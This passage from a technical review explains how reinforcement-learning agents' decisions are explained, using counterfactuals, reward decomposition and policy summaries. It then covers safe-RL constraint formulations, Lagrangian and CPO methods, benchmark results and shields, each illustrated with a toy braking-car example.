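### Counterfactual states

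A counterfactual state is a state close to the present one in which the agent would act differently. For tree A at (10, 2), the nearest one with the same speed is (6, 2), so the explanation is "the car would have braked if the wall had been 6 units away". For tree B, the distance is 5 units. This explanation is more useful than the Shapley values because an engineer can compare the distance to the wall with the car's stopping distance.

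When an agent's input is an image, the smallest change that alters its action may be a scatter of pixels that means nothing to a person. Some methods therefore train a network to generate plausible alternative images. Saulières describes a method by Olson and colleagues (2021) in which one network compresses the image while discarding information about the action, and another redraws it to suit a different action. The method can still produce strange images. When it was used to generate a Ms. Pac-Man screen on which the agent would go left instead of right, it produced one without Ms. Pac-Man. A later method by Huber and colleagues kept Ms. Pac-Man at least partly visible.

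Even a plausible state may be impossible for the agent to reach. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) therefore look for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the counterfactual one. The car can get from (10, 2) to (6, 2) by keeping its speed for two steps.

### Splitting the reward

The explanations so far concern what the agent observes, but people may also want to know what an action is expected to achieve. Reward decomposition shows this by splitting the reward into meaningful parts and keeping a separate Q-value for each. The car's reward has two parts, road covered and the crash penalty, so Q = Q(road) + Q(crash).

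*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the *reward difference explanation* for two actions as

Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = **Q**(s, a₁) − **Q**(s, a₂)

where **Q** is the list of separate values. Here it is for tree B at (6, 2), with γ = 0.9 and the car following tree B after the first action.

| | Road | Crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4.8 | −8.1 | −3.3 |
| Brake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
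| Difference | +3.8 | −8.1 | −4.3 |

The bottom row shows that accelerating is a bad choice because the car gains 3.8 points for road but loses 8.1 points for the crash.

Such a list becomes long when the reward has many parts. A *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens it to the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. In the choice of braking over accelerating, avoiding the crash is enough, because its advantage of 8.1 is larger than the total disadvantage of 3.8. If the reward also had a small fuel term that favoured braking, the explanation would leave it out. The full version adds just enough of the disadvantages to show that every listed advantage is needed.

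The table for tree B uses exact values from simulating the car, but a trained agent has only estimates. If the agent had never crashed after accelerating at (6, 2), its estimate for the crash part might still be zero, and the explanation would show a gain in road and no loss from crashing. This would correctly describe why the agent accelerates but be wrong about what happens next. An engineer could learn a lot from that explanation, but it might falsely reassure a passenger.

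Reward decomposition also needs a reward that divides into parts people understand. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports that people found raw rewards and costs overwhelming for complex policies, and uses demonstrations instead. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), however, Septon, Huber and colleagues generally found decomposition more useful than a summary of behaviour for identifying an agent's priorities.

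Some rewards are not divided into parts, such as when developers train a language model on human feedback and a reward model learned from people's comparisons gives each whole response one score. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) traces a high score back to the training comparisons that contributed to it by looking for a weighted mixture of them whose features match the response. The nearest comparison alone might be too different from the response to explain its score. Several mixtures may match equally well, so the explanation may not be unique.

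### Expected outcomes and sequences

A more direct approach is to show what will happen. At (6, 2), an expected-outcome explanation of tree B's choice would be that the car will go to (3, 3), then (1, 2), and then hit the wall. A reader can see the problem without knowing about Q-values or stopping distances.

A Q-value alone does not contain this information. Under either tree, keeping speed at (6, 2) and braking at (4, 3) both have a value of 2.9, but the first leaves the car three units from the wall and the second leaves it one unit away. The explainer therefore needs a world model or a record of outcomes from training. Saulières describes several versions. Cruz and colleagues record the probability of reaching the goal and the number of steps it takes. Yau and colleagues train a map of the places an agent expects to visit, and show it for a taxi on its way to a passenger. When outcomes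 depend on chance, Saulières and colleagues show the best, worst and most probable futures.

Other methods search a completed run for the steps that decided its outcome. When tree B crashes from (9, 0), the decisive step is the acceleration at (6, 2), although the last two states, (3, 3) and (1, 2), look the most alarming. A counterfactual sequence, which replays the run with a different action, would find this step, because either braking or keeping speed there avoids the crash, whereas a saliency map of the final frame would miss it. *TREX* (2026) applies explanations based on trajectories (sequences of states and actions) to agents that pursue several objectives at once.

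### Summaries of a policy

Nobody can watch every run, so summaries select a few. HIGHLIGHTS, by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir (2018), picks important states and shows each with the steps just before and after it. It measures the importance of a state by how much the choice of action matters there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

These are the values for four states that the car passes through under tree B.

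| State | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 6.61 | 6.61 | 7.34 | 0.73 |
| (6, 2) | 1 | 2.9 | −3.3 | 6.2 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | −10 | −10 | 11 |
| (1, 2) | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The formula assigns no importance to (1, 2), where the crash is certain, and considerable importance to (6, 2), where tree B makes its mistake. It assigns even more to (2, 2), where tree B correctly brakes, so a one-scene summary would show the car stopping in front of the wall. A longer summary could include the mistake if the recorded runs contain it. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selects more varied scenes, which should help when many of the top-scoring states look alike.

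As an alternative to choosing scenes by importance, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* describes demonstrations that gradually become harder. Summaries can also take the form of text or rules. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) evaluate written explanations by converting them into rules, and report that the rules perform satisfactorily on certain tasks. This check is useful because a fluent sentence about a policy can easily be wrong. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses a technique that learns logical rules from examples.

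### What researchers choose to explain

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* calls the explanation of whole policies a less mature area. Saulières counts more works on policies (176) than on single actions (90) or sequences (13), but only 29 of the 176 summarise a policy's behaviour. Half of the 176 concern readable policies or readable surrogates, and another 49 make the states, rewards or other parts of the decision problem readable. The three totals overlap because some works are counted more than once.

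The influence of classifier research may explain the shortage of work on sequences. Saulières does not test this idea, but the survey's other counts are consistent with it. Of 54 works on the features behind an action, 32 use saliency maps and 15 use SHAP or LIME, two general-purpose tools first applied mainly to classifiers. SHAP approximates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model around one input.

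Sequences may also get less attention because they are harder to explain. There are many alternatives to consider; for example, with three actions, a run of ten steps has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible action sequences. The classification also makes the gap look larger than it is. Thirteen works that summarise a policy by showing sequences are counted as explaining the policy, and five that justify an action by the sequence it leads to are counted as explaining the action. Even with these added, sequences would remain far behind. The survey covers papers only up to 2024, so it misses the newest work. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes recent studies as moving from static attribution towards behaviour and counterfactuals.

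Evaluation is limited for all three targets. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 (23%) compare their explanations with those of another method, and 55 (23%) include a user study. Researchers also disagree about whether evaluations should include people. Milani and colleagues want standard benchmarks with human participants. Xiong and colleagues left people out of their benchmark, partly because of the cost and partly because people tend to prefer simple, persuasive explanations whether or not they are accurate.

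## What safe reinforcement learning means by safe

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning define safety as a condition on an agent's behaviour and measure whether the agent meets it, rather than relying on explanations, which can persuade people that an unsafe agent is safe. They use several such conditions, and a policy can meet one but fail another.

### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP adds two things to the ordinary decision problem: a cost function c(s, a), which scores harm as the reward function scores success, and a limit b. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, allow any number of costs, each with its own limit. With one cost, the problem is to

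maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

where the expectation averages over starting states and over any randomness in the policy and the environment.

In the car example, suppose that a step ending in a crash has a cost of 1 and any other step has a cost of 0. This cost replaces the crash penalty, so the reward now counts only road. If crashes are not discounted, the expected cost is the share of runs that end in a crash. Suppose also that the car starts from a standstill, ten units from the wall in 99% of runs and nine units away in the other 1%. Tree B always crashes from nine units and never from ten, so its expected cost is 0.01, which meets a limit of 0.02.

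A better learner would not fix this. With γ = 0.9, tree B collects 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 + 1.46 = 6.69 points of road from nine before it hits the wall, while the best drive that ends safely collects 6.53. Because the limit allows some crashing and crashing scores slightly higher, a policy that solves this problem exactly will crash from nine every time.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong argue in *SB-TRPO* (2025) that a positive limit suits costs such as wear or battery use, where a little more does little harm, but not collisions.

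### Four conditions compared

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways to formulate the safety constraint. Most of the disagreement about what "safe" means concerns four conditions.

| Notion of safety | Condition on the car | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Crashes per run average at most 0.02 | Meets it |
| Probability of violation | The chance of a crash in a run is at most 0.02 | Meets it |
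| No violation | The chance of a crash is zero | Fails |
| Safety during training | The car never crashes while learning either | Depends on how the agent learned |

If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, expected cost and the probability of violation are equal for the car because a crash ends the run. They differ when a violation can last for many steps. A robot that spends 100 steps in a forbidden zone in 1% of its runs has an expected cost of 1 but a violation probability of 0.01. The probability can never exceed the undiscounted expected cost, so an engineer can enforce a limit on probability by putting the same limit on expected cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result and notes that the two conditions are still not equivalent. The robot, for example, would meet a limit of 0.02 on probability but not on expected cost.

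An average also doesn't show how much runs vary. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If average damage must not exceed 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. One run in six then has no damage, while about 13% have more than ten units. If damage must not exceed 5 in any run, the best policy goes left exactly five times. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, so the stricter condition doesn't reduce the average reward here. *Saute RL* (2022) reports similar variation in a benchmark, where a baseline's cost averaged 1.02 and was zero in at least 90% of runs, but reached 39 at the 99th percentile.

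Safety during training is the hardest condition to meet. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the constraint to hold with probability one even while the agent learns. The Q-learning agent that started from a table of zeros could not meet this requirement, because it learned by crashing. An agent needs some prior knowledge to do so. Given the rule that braking cuts the speed by one per step, for example, it could compute which states to avoid without entering them.

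*Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) gave its agent features based on the distance to the goal and to hazards. The agent took no unsafe actions during training in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, while agents trained with three standard methods took some. A shield can also block unsafe actions during training, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that this need not lower the agent's eventual performance. Many researchers don't address safety during training. Wagner and colleagues, for example, assume that training takes place in simulation and consider only the finished policy.

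### Putting a price on cost

The simplest way to discourage crashes is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but the right size is hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot spent far too much time outside the area, and with 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty automatically. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ acts as a price. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the price:

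λ ← max(0, λ + α(expected cost − b))

The price rises while the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, and α sets how fast.

The car example shows how this can go wrong. Crashing from nine gains the agent 0.15 points over the best safe drive. Crashing from ten gains only 0.07, because the safe drive from there can stay at top speed for one more step and collect 7.42 points instead of 7.34. The best policy therefore depends on the penalty for crashing.

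| Price of a crash | Best policy | Expected crashes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | Crash from both starts | 1 |
| Between 0.07 and 0.15 | Crash only from nine | 0.01 |
| Above 0.15 | Never crash | 0 |

Suppose the limit is 0.02, the penalty for crashing starts at zero and the agent finds the best policy in every round. The penalty rises until it passes 0.07, when the expected number of crashes per run drops from 1 to 0.01. That is under the limit, so the penalty falls until the agent crashes in every run again. The penalty rises 98 times as fast as it falls, so rounds in which the agent always crashes are rare, and the long-run average is 0.02 crashes per run. But no single round's policy averages exactly 0.02. The exact solution crashes from nine every time and from ten at random, about 1% of the time. No fixed penalty is enough to produce this policy, because at the penalty where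 it is optimal, the agent does equally well by crashing from ten or stopping.

Two theorems describe this situation in general. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with the right penalty weight, the best achievable value equals the best value under the limit. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy meets the limit with some margin. This result covers only the value, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the method may still fail to find the policy. In its example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible elsewhere, and no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees a policy that does this. The paper proves that the agent's behaviour meets the constraints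 in the long run if the penalty weight keeps changing, but an engineer cannot stop the process and keep the latest policy. The paper therefore proposes updating the penalty weight even after deployment and giving it to the policy as an extra input. This is sensible for time spent in regions, but it would mean that the car sometimes followed a policy that was certain to crash.

If the cost limit is zero, no policy can stay strictly below it, because costs are never negative. This violates Paternain and colleagues' assumption that some policy can. Wagner and colleagues point out that the Lagrange multiplier can then only rise, which makes the result sensitive to its initial value.

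In practice the agent also takes time to respond when the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) changes. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) found that the weight and the cost oscillate and overshoot, so the agent breaks its constraint during training. Its remedy, borrowed from control engineering, is to adjust the weight according to how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and how fast that excess is changing, as well as the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to set a separate weight for each state, but finds that this makes the oscillation worse unless something stabilises it.

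### Constrained policy optimisation

The Lagrangian method promises nothing about the policies it passes through on the way. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep each of them close to the limit. An update has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how much more reward and cost each action brings than the policy's average in that state.
2. Among policies close to the current one, choose the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. "Close" means that the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ, is at most δ.
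3. If no nearby policy meets the limit, ignore the reward and cut the cost as fast as possible.

Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact update the expected discounted cost is at most

b + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from taking the new policy's action once and then following the old policy. For the car, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, ε could be as large as 1. The extra term would then be 12.7 crashes, and since a run can contain only one, the guarantee would rule nothing out. The algorithm used in practice also approximates the update and estimates everything from samples, so the bound does not strictly apply to it.

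CPO did much better than the bound in experiments. It held the cost near the limit in the simulated tasks, while a Lagrangian baseline overcorrected or undercorrected and let the cost jump when the four-legged robot learned to run. But CPO limits the average cost of each policy, so it could still accept tree B.

### Results on benchmarks

Most recent comparisons use *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym. Its simulated robots have to reach goals, push objects or run while avoiding hazards or keeping below a speed limit. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a robot can be unsafe for 25 steps out of 1,000 and stay within the limit.

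Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and also counted the runs with no violation at all. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, leaving some freedom to improve the reward. The results are for the harder version of a task in which a simple robot navigates to a goal. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms, here combined with a Lagrangian penalty.

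| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

Three of the four algorithms would meet the customary cost limit of 25, yet SB-TRPO violated the constraint in about a third of its runs. CPO was the safest but had a negative reward. The mean cost is a poor guide to the share of runs without violations, since SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian have nearly the same mean cost but differ by 11 percentage points in that share. Results were much better on easier tasks, and SB-TRPO had no violations in 99% of runs when a car had to drive in a circle.

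*SGPC* (2026) reports a mean cost of 12.6 for its own method and 21.3 for a Lagrangian method on an easier version of the goal task, with the usual limit of 25. Its method also earned a higher reward (25.6 against 20.6). During training, SGPC tries small random changes to the policy's action and steers the policy towards those that a learned model predicts will have a lower cost. SGPC's cost still had a standard deviation of 16.7, so some runs probably went over 25. On one of the running tasks, the Lagrangian method's cost averaged 195 and SGPC's was zero.

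*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian kept its mean cost under the limit in 96% of the 24 cases but had the best reward among safe methods in only two. P3O did so in eight and stayed under the limit in 71%. When the robots received camera images instead of sensor readings, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

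Tomilin and colleagues also repeated their training with different random seeds. With five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for a final score still extended about 22% either side of the mean. The SB-TRPO and SGPC experiments also used five seeds, so small differences between methods in such comparisons may be noise.

### Readable constraints

None of the four conditions depends on whether a person can read the policy. From standing starts, the neural copy of tree A meets even the strict condition of no violation, although it is unreadable, while the readable tree B fails it.

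Interpretability matters more for the constraint, because people have to agree on it. Wachi and colleagues describe constraints written in temporal logic or natural language. For the car, "always d > 0" is short and exact, and a reviewer who saw it next to a limit of 0.02 crashes per run could object to the limit before anyone trained an agent. "Stop well before the wall" is easier for most people to read, but a person or a model has to translate "well before" into a distance. The agent then follows that translation, which may be harder to read than the original sentence and may be wrong.

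### Learning a constraint from demonstrations

Some constraints are hard to write down at all, such as which terrain will flip an off-road vehicle. In inverse constraint learning, an algorithm infers the constraint from an expert's safe behaviour. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, analyse a method by Kim and colleagues that assumes the reward is known and looks for rewarding behaviour that the expert avoided:

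1. Begin with a constraint that allows everything.
2. For each task, train a learner to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
3. Train a classifier to tell the states the learners visit from the states the experts visit. Its output becomes the new constraint.
4. Return to step 2.

In symbols, step 3 picks the constraint c that maximises the average over tasks of J(learner, c) − J(expert, c), where J is the total cost that c assigns to a policy's behaviour.

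Suppose tree A is the expert, demonstrating from all ten standing starts, and the reward again counts only road. With no constraint, the learner that starts from nine takes the drive that crashes, through (3, 3) and (1, 2). Tree A never visits those states, so the classifier forbids them. This is useful, but they are states from which a crash is unavoidable, not crashes themselves.

Qadri and colleagues prove that this happens in general. An expert who never fails also never enters a state where failure has become inevitable, so demonstrations cannot distinguish such states from failure itself. With a perfect solver and an expert who visits every safe state, the method recovers the whole set of states where failure is inevitable, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube. For the car, these states are (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 3).

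That set is correct only for a car with the same brakes. If better brakes cut the speed by two per step, only (1, 3) would still be doomed, and the learned constraint would forbid three safe states. The rule "don't hit the wall" would not need to change. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid, which should come closer to the true rule.

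Tree A also breaks the assumption that the expert visits every safe state. In the next round the learner may not enter (3, 3) or (1, 2), so from nine it takes the best safe drive, which passes through (4, 2). A car there needs only one of its four units of road to stop, but Tree A brakes earlier than it needs to and never visits that state, so the classifier forbids it too. Something similar may explain a result in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), where a method of this kind cut the cost by 91% on a Safety-Gymnasium task but kept only 14% of the reward.

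An engineer who listed the forbidden states for the car would probably notice that (4, 2) does not belong. Such an error is harder to notice in a realistic system. Qadri and colleagues' constraint was a three-layer neural network, trained on about 200 demonstrations of a simulated vehicle steering round a circular obstacle. Because the vehicle's state was only a position and a heading, they could check the constraint by plotting it beside the correct set, which they had computed separately. The robots in Wagner and colleagues' experiments have states of up to 88 numbers, which is too many to plot a constraint over.

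## Shields and how their decisions can be explained

With shielding, engineers write the specification themselves instead of having an algorithm infer it from demonstrations. They also describe how the environment behaves, and a program works out which actions could lead to a violation. A component called a shield then blocks those actions under any policy. The shield comes with a proof but is usually a table too long for anyone to read. Researchers have recently begun to explain these tables with decision trees.

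### From a specification to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields to reinforcement learning from work on reactive systems, which respond continuously to their surroundings. Their method needs a specification in temporal logic and an abstraction, which is a simplified world model that includes everything the environment might do. For the car, the specification is G(d > 0), where G means "always". The program then takes four steps:

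1. Turn the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that follows a run step by step and enters an error state at the first violation.
2. Combine the automaton and the abstraction into a game. The agent chooses actions, and the environment chooses any response that the abstraction permits.
3. Find the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever.
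4. Allow an action only if every possible response keeps the game inside the winning region.

In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. The inflow can reach 2 litres per second, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds once the agent opens it. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because 94 + 3 × 2 = 100. The program found this limit, which is not in the specification, by planning ahead in a game with 602 states.

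A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds of shield enforce the specification and block an action only if, according to the abstraction, it could lead to a violation that no later action could rule out. An agent behind a post-shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

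### Risk and the car's shield

If the environment is random, the program needs probabilities as well. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state s as the lowest probability, over all policies, of violating the specification within the next h steps:

risk(s, h) = min P(violation within h steps from s)

The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

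risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold ε. The definition of risk assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action, so even the most cautious behaviour afterwards cannot lower a high risk.

A program can compute these numbers by working backwards from the crash. For the car, the first pass finds (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), the states where every action immediately hits the wall. The second pass adds (3, 3), where the car's best action is to brake, which takes it to (1, 2). The third pass adds no states. An ideal learner could have recovered the same four doomed states from demonstrations, but here the program derives them from the car's motion.

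The same result follows from a formula. An action that gives the car speed v′ moves it v′ units, and full braking then takes it another (v′ − 1) + … + 1 units. The total is v′(v′ + 1)/2, so with ε = 0 the shield allows the action if

d > v′(v′ + 1)/2

| Speed now | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always | always | d > 1 |
| 1 | always | d > 1 | d > 3 |
| 2 | d > 1 | d > 3 | d > 6 |
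| 3 | d > 3 | d > 6 | d > 6 |

When tree B drives from (9, 0), the shield intervenes once, at (6, 2), where accelerating and then stopping would take more than 6 units. If it substitutes braking, the car stops at distance 5. The shield never interferes with tree A from a standing start. It also lets an agent keep its speed at (6, 2), which tree A doesn't do, so a learner can still find the best safe drive. A Q-learning agent with this shield never crashes from a standing start, even in its first run, when its table is all zeros.

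The horizon must also be long enough. With h = 2, the shield would allow tree B's acceleration at (6, 2), because the crash comes on the third step. Three steps are enough for this car, but harder problems may need many more.

### Accepting some risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) extended shields to environments where no policy is perfectly safe. The shield uses a relative threshold, allowing an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action. If the safest action has a risk of 2% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows risks up to 4%. Some action is therefore always available. But if the safest action has no risk, any δ above zero blocks every risky action.

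They tested the method on Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps. Leaving the dots and the score out of the model cut it from roughly 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². During 300 training episodes on the smallest board, which had one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. On the largest board, which had four ghosts, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent won no games with or without it, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

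Risk can build up over a run even when a shield limits the risk of each action. Suppose a shield allows any action with a risk of up to 5%, and an agent takes ten actions that each carry an avoidable 5% chance of an immediate crash. The chance of a crash during the run is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found such a failure in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In a power-management test where the limit on violations was 1%, a greedy agent with a shield that judged each action separately violated the specification with probability 47.9%, the same as without a shield.

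They also prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a decision problem in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and one that certainly causes a violation. If the limit is 50%, a policy may choose the unsafe action in one of the two states but not in both. The shield must decide whether to block that action based only on the state the agent reaches, with no information about what the policy would have done in the other. This conflict does not arise when the limit is zero, so the car's shield has both properties.

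Heck and colleagues' own shields use the history of the run to stay within the limit. In the power-management test, one of them held violations to 1.0% while allowing 79% of the agent's choices. A zero-risk shield allowed 77%, so accepting some risk gave the agent little extra freedom. The gain was larger in some other tests.

### Three levels of explanation

The car's shield fits in a small table because a simple formula describes it, but most shields have no such formula. The program checks every state and action and stores the results, and the proof of correctness doesn't require anyone to understand them. One shield that Rieder and colleagues computed, for a car on a three-lane highway, has 232,216 entries.

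A decision tree can represent the same table more compactly, but a shield often permits several actions in a state, and a tree that must separate all these combinations grows large. Rieder and colleagues therefore divide the explanation into three levels. They first sort states into four classes, which for the car are as follows.

| Class | Meaning | The car's states |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the threshold | 24 |
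| Critical | Some actions are within it and some are not | 12 |
| Dangerous | Every action exceeds it, but no violation has happened yet | 4 |
| Unsafe | The specification is already violated | those after a crash |

In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the action with the lowest risk. For the car, this rule has no effect, because all three actions have a risk of 1 in every dangerous state. An engineer would probably prefer a fixed fallback such as braking, which at least reduces the speed of the crash.

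**Level 1** is a decision tree that classifies each state. Rieder and colleagues require it to have 100% fidelity to the classification. For the car, five nodes are enough. A state is safe if the car has room to accelerate and still stop, critical if it only has room to brake, and dangerous otherwise.

**Level 2** explains which actions the shield allows in the agent's current part of the state space. At (6, 2) the car is in a critical state. In every critical state the shield allows braking and blocks accelerating, so the tree needs only one test to decide whether the car may keep its speed, which is whether d > v(v + 1)/2. Here 6 is more than 3, so the car may keep its speed.

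**Level 3** shows what could happen after a blocked action. The program assumes that the agent takes the blocked action and then always chooses the safest action available. It collects the most probable runs that end in a violation until their combined probability reaches the threshold, and joins them into a tree. For accelerating at (6, 2), the tree contains a single run, the same crash as in tree B. This level is an expected-outcome explanation, but its outcomes assume the safest choices after the blocked action rather than the agent's own policy.

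### Frozen Lake, highways and taxiing aircraft

Rieder and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it, and each move has a 5% chance of going in an unintended direction. The shield's threshold was 7.5%. On one map, the shield blocked a move north, and the explanation in the level 3 tree was a set of runs that end in a hole and have a combined probability of 8%.

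They then generated random maps from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 squares, ten of each size. When about 15% of the squares were holes, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the tables. With 4% holes, the trees stayed small even on the largest maps. With 20% they grew, because holes close together make it harder to separate critical squares from dangerous ones. The size of an explanation therefore depends on how the hazards interact as well as on the number of states.

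In the highway tests, a car must stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. In the taxiing tests, an aircraft must stay within 0.8 metres of the centreline and 20° of the correct heading. The risk threshold is zero in both, so the shield allows no risk. Tree sizes below are counted in nodes.

| Test | Entries in the table | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 trees, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
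| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the saving comes from replacing the table with any kind of tree. Splitting the tree into levels helps a lot in the two highway tests with variable speed, but in three of the other four tests, the level 1 tree and an average level 2 tree together have more nodes than the single tree. Averages can also hide large trees, such as a level 2 tree with 81 nodes in the two-lane test with variable speed. For the largest test, the appendix gives different sizes from the table, just under 70 nodes for level 1 and an average of 36 for level 2, but either pair is far below 555.

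Rieder and colleagues measured explainability only by the number of nodes and left a user study to future work. This is a gap because a smaller tree is not always quicker to use. A perfectly balanced tree with 555 nodes needs at most nine comparisons to reach an answer, while balanced trees with 57 and 45 nodes need up to five each, or ten in total. The levels may help because a person can stop after the first one, knowing that the situation is critical, but only a user study could confirm this.

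### When the world model is wrong

Rieder and colleagues trained agents in the highway environment with and without a shield. In the largest test, the shielded agent had a small number of crashes during training, although the threshold was zero, because the world model did not match the simulator exactly. The simulator's speed changes depended on the agent's previous action, and the researchers had added that action to the model, but some mismatch remained.

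The proof does not cover behaviour outside the model. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, any run that departs from the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, so the shield is not required to keep the agent safe after that point. The explanations have the same weakness, since the program derives them from the same model. Suppose the toy car's brakes fail for one step. At (4, 2) the shield allows the car to keep its speed, and the explanation is that 4 is more than 3. The car moves to (2, 2), the brakes fail, and it hits the wall, a risk the explanation did not mention.

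One response is to build the uncertainty into the model. If the brakes might fail for one step in any drive, keeping speed at v = 2 requires more than 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 units instead of 3, and accelerating requires more than 9 instead of 6. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops this idea for random environments whose probabilities are uncertain. Its shields have to work even if an adversary chooses among the possible probabilities. This makes the agent more cautious, and an engineer still has to decide what could go wrong. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns the model from data and keeps adjusting the shield. The agent then has to explore to improve the model, which conflicts with keeping it safe while the model is still poor.

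An explanation could also help people find errors in the model. A driver who knew that the brakes were unreliable might object to the explanation "4 is more than 3", but could hardly object to one of the 232,216 entries in a table. Rieder and colleagues did not test this use.

### How much the predicates contribute

The five-node tree for the car is short because its tests contain the stopping-distance formula. A tree that could only compare d and v with fixed numbers would need at least 15 nodes to separate the same classes. Rieder and colleagues also supplied such *predicates* by hand. For the highway, these included the distance that would remain if the car accelerated, and whether it was next to another vehicle. They report that one more predicate for the special cases in the largest test would have made the level 1 tree much smaller. However, they add that writing it takes detailed knowledge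 of the problem.

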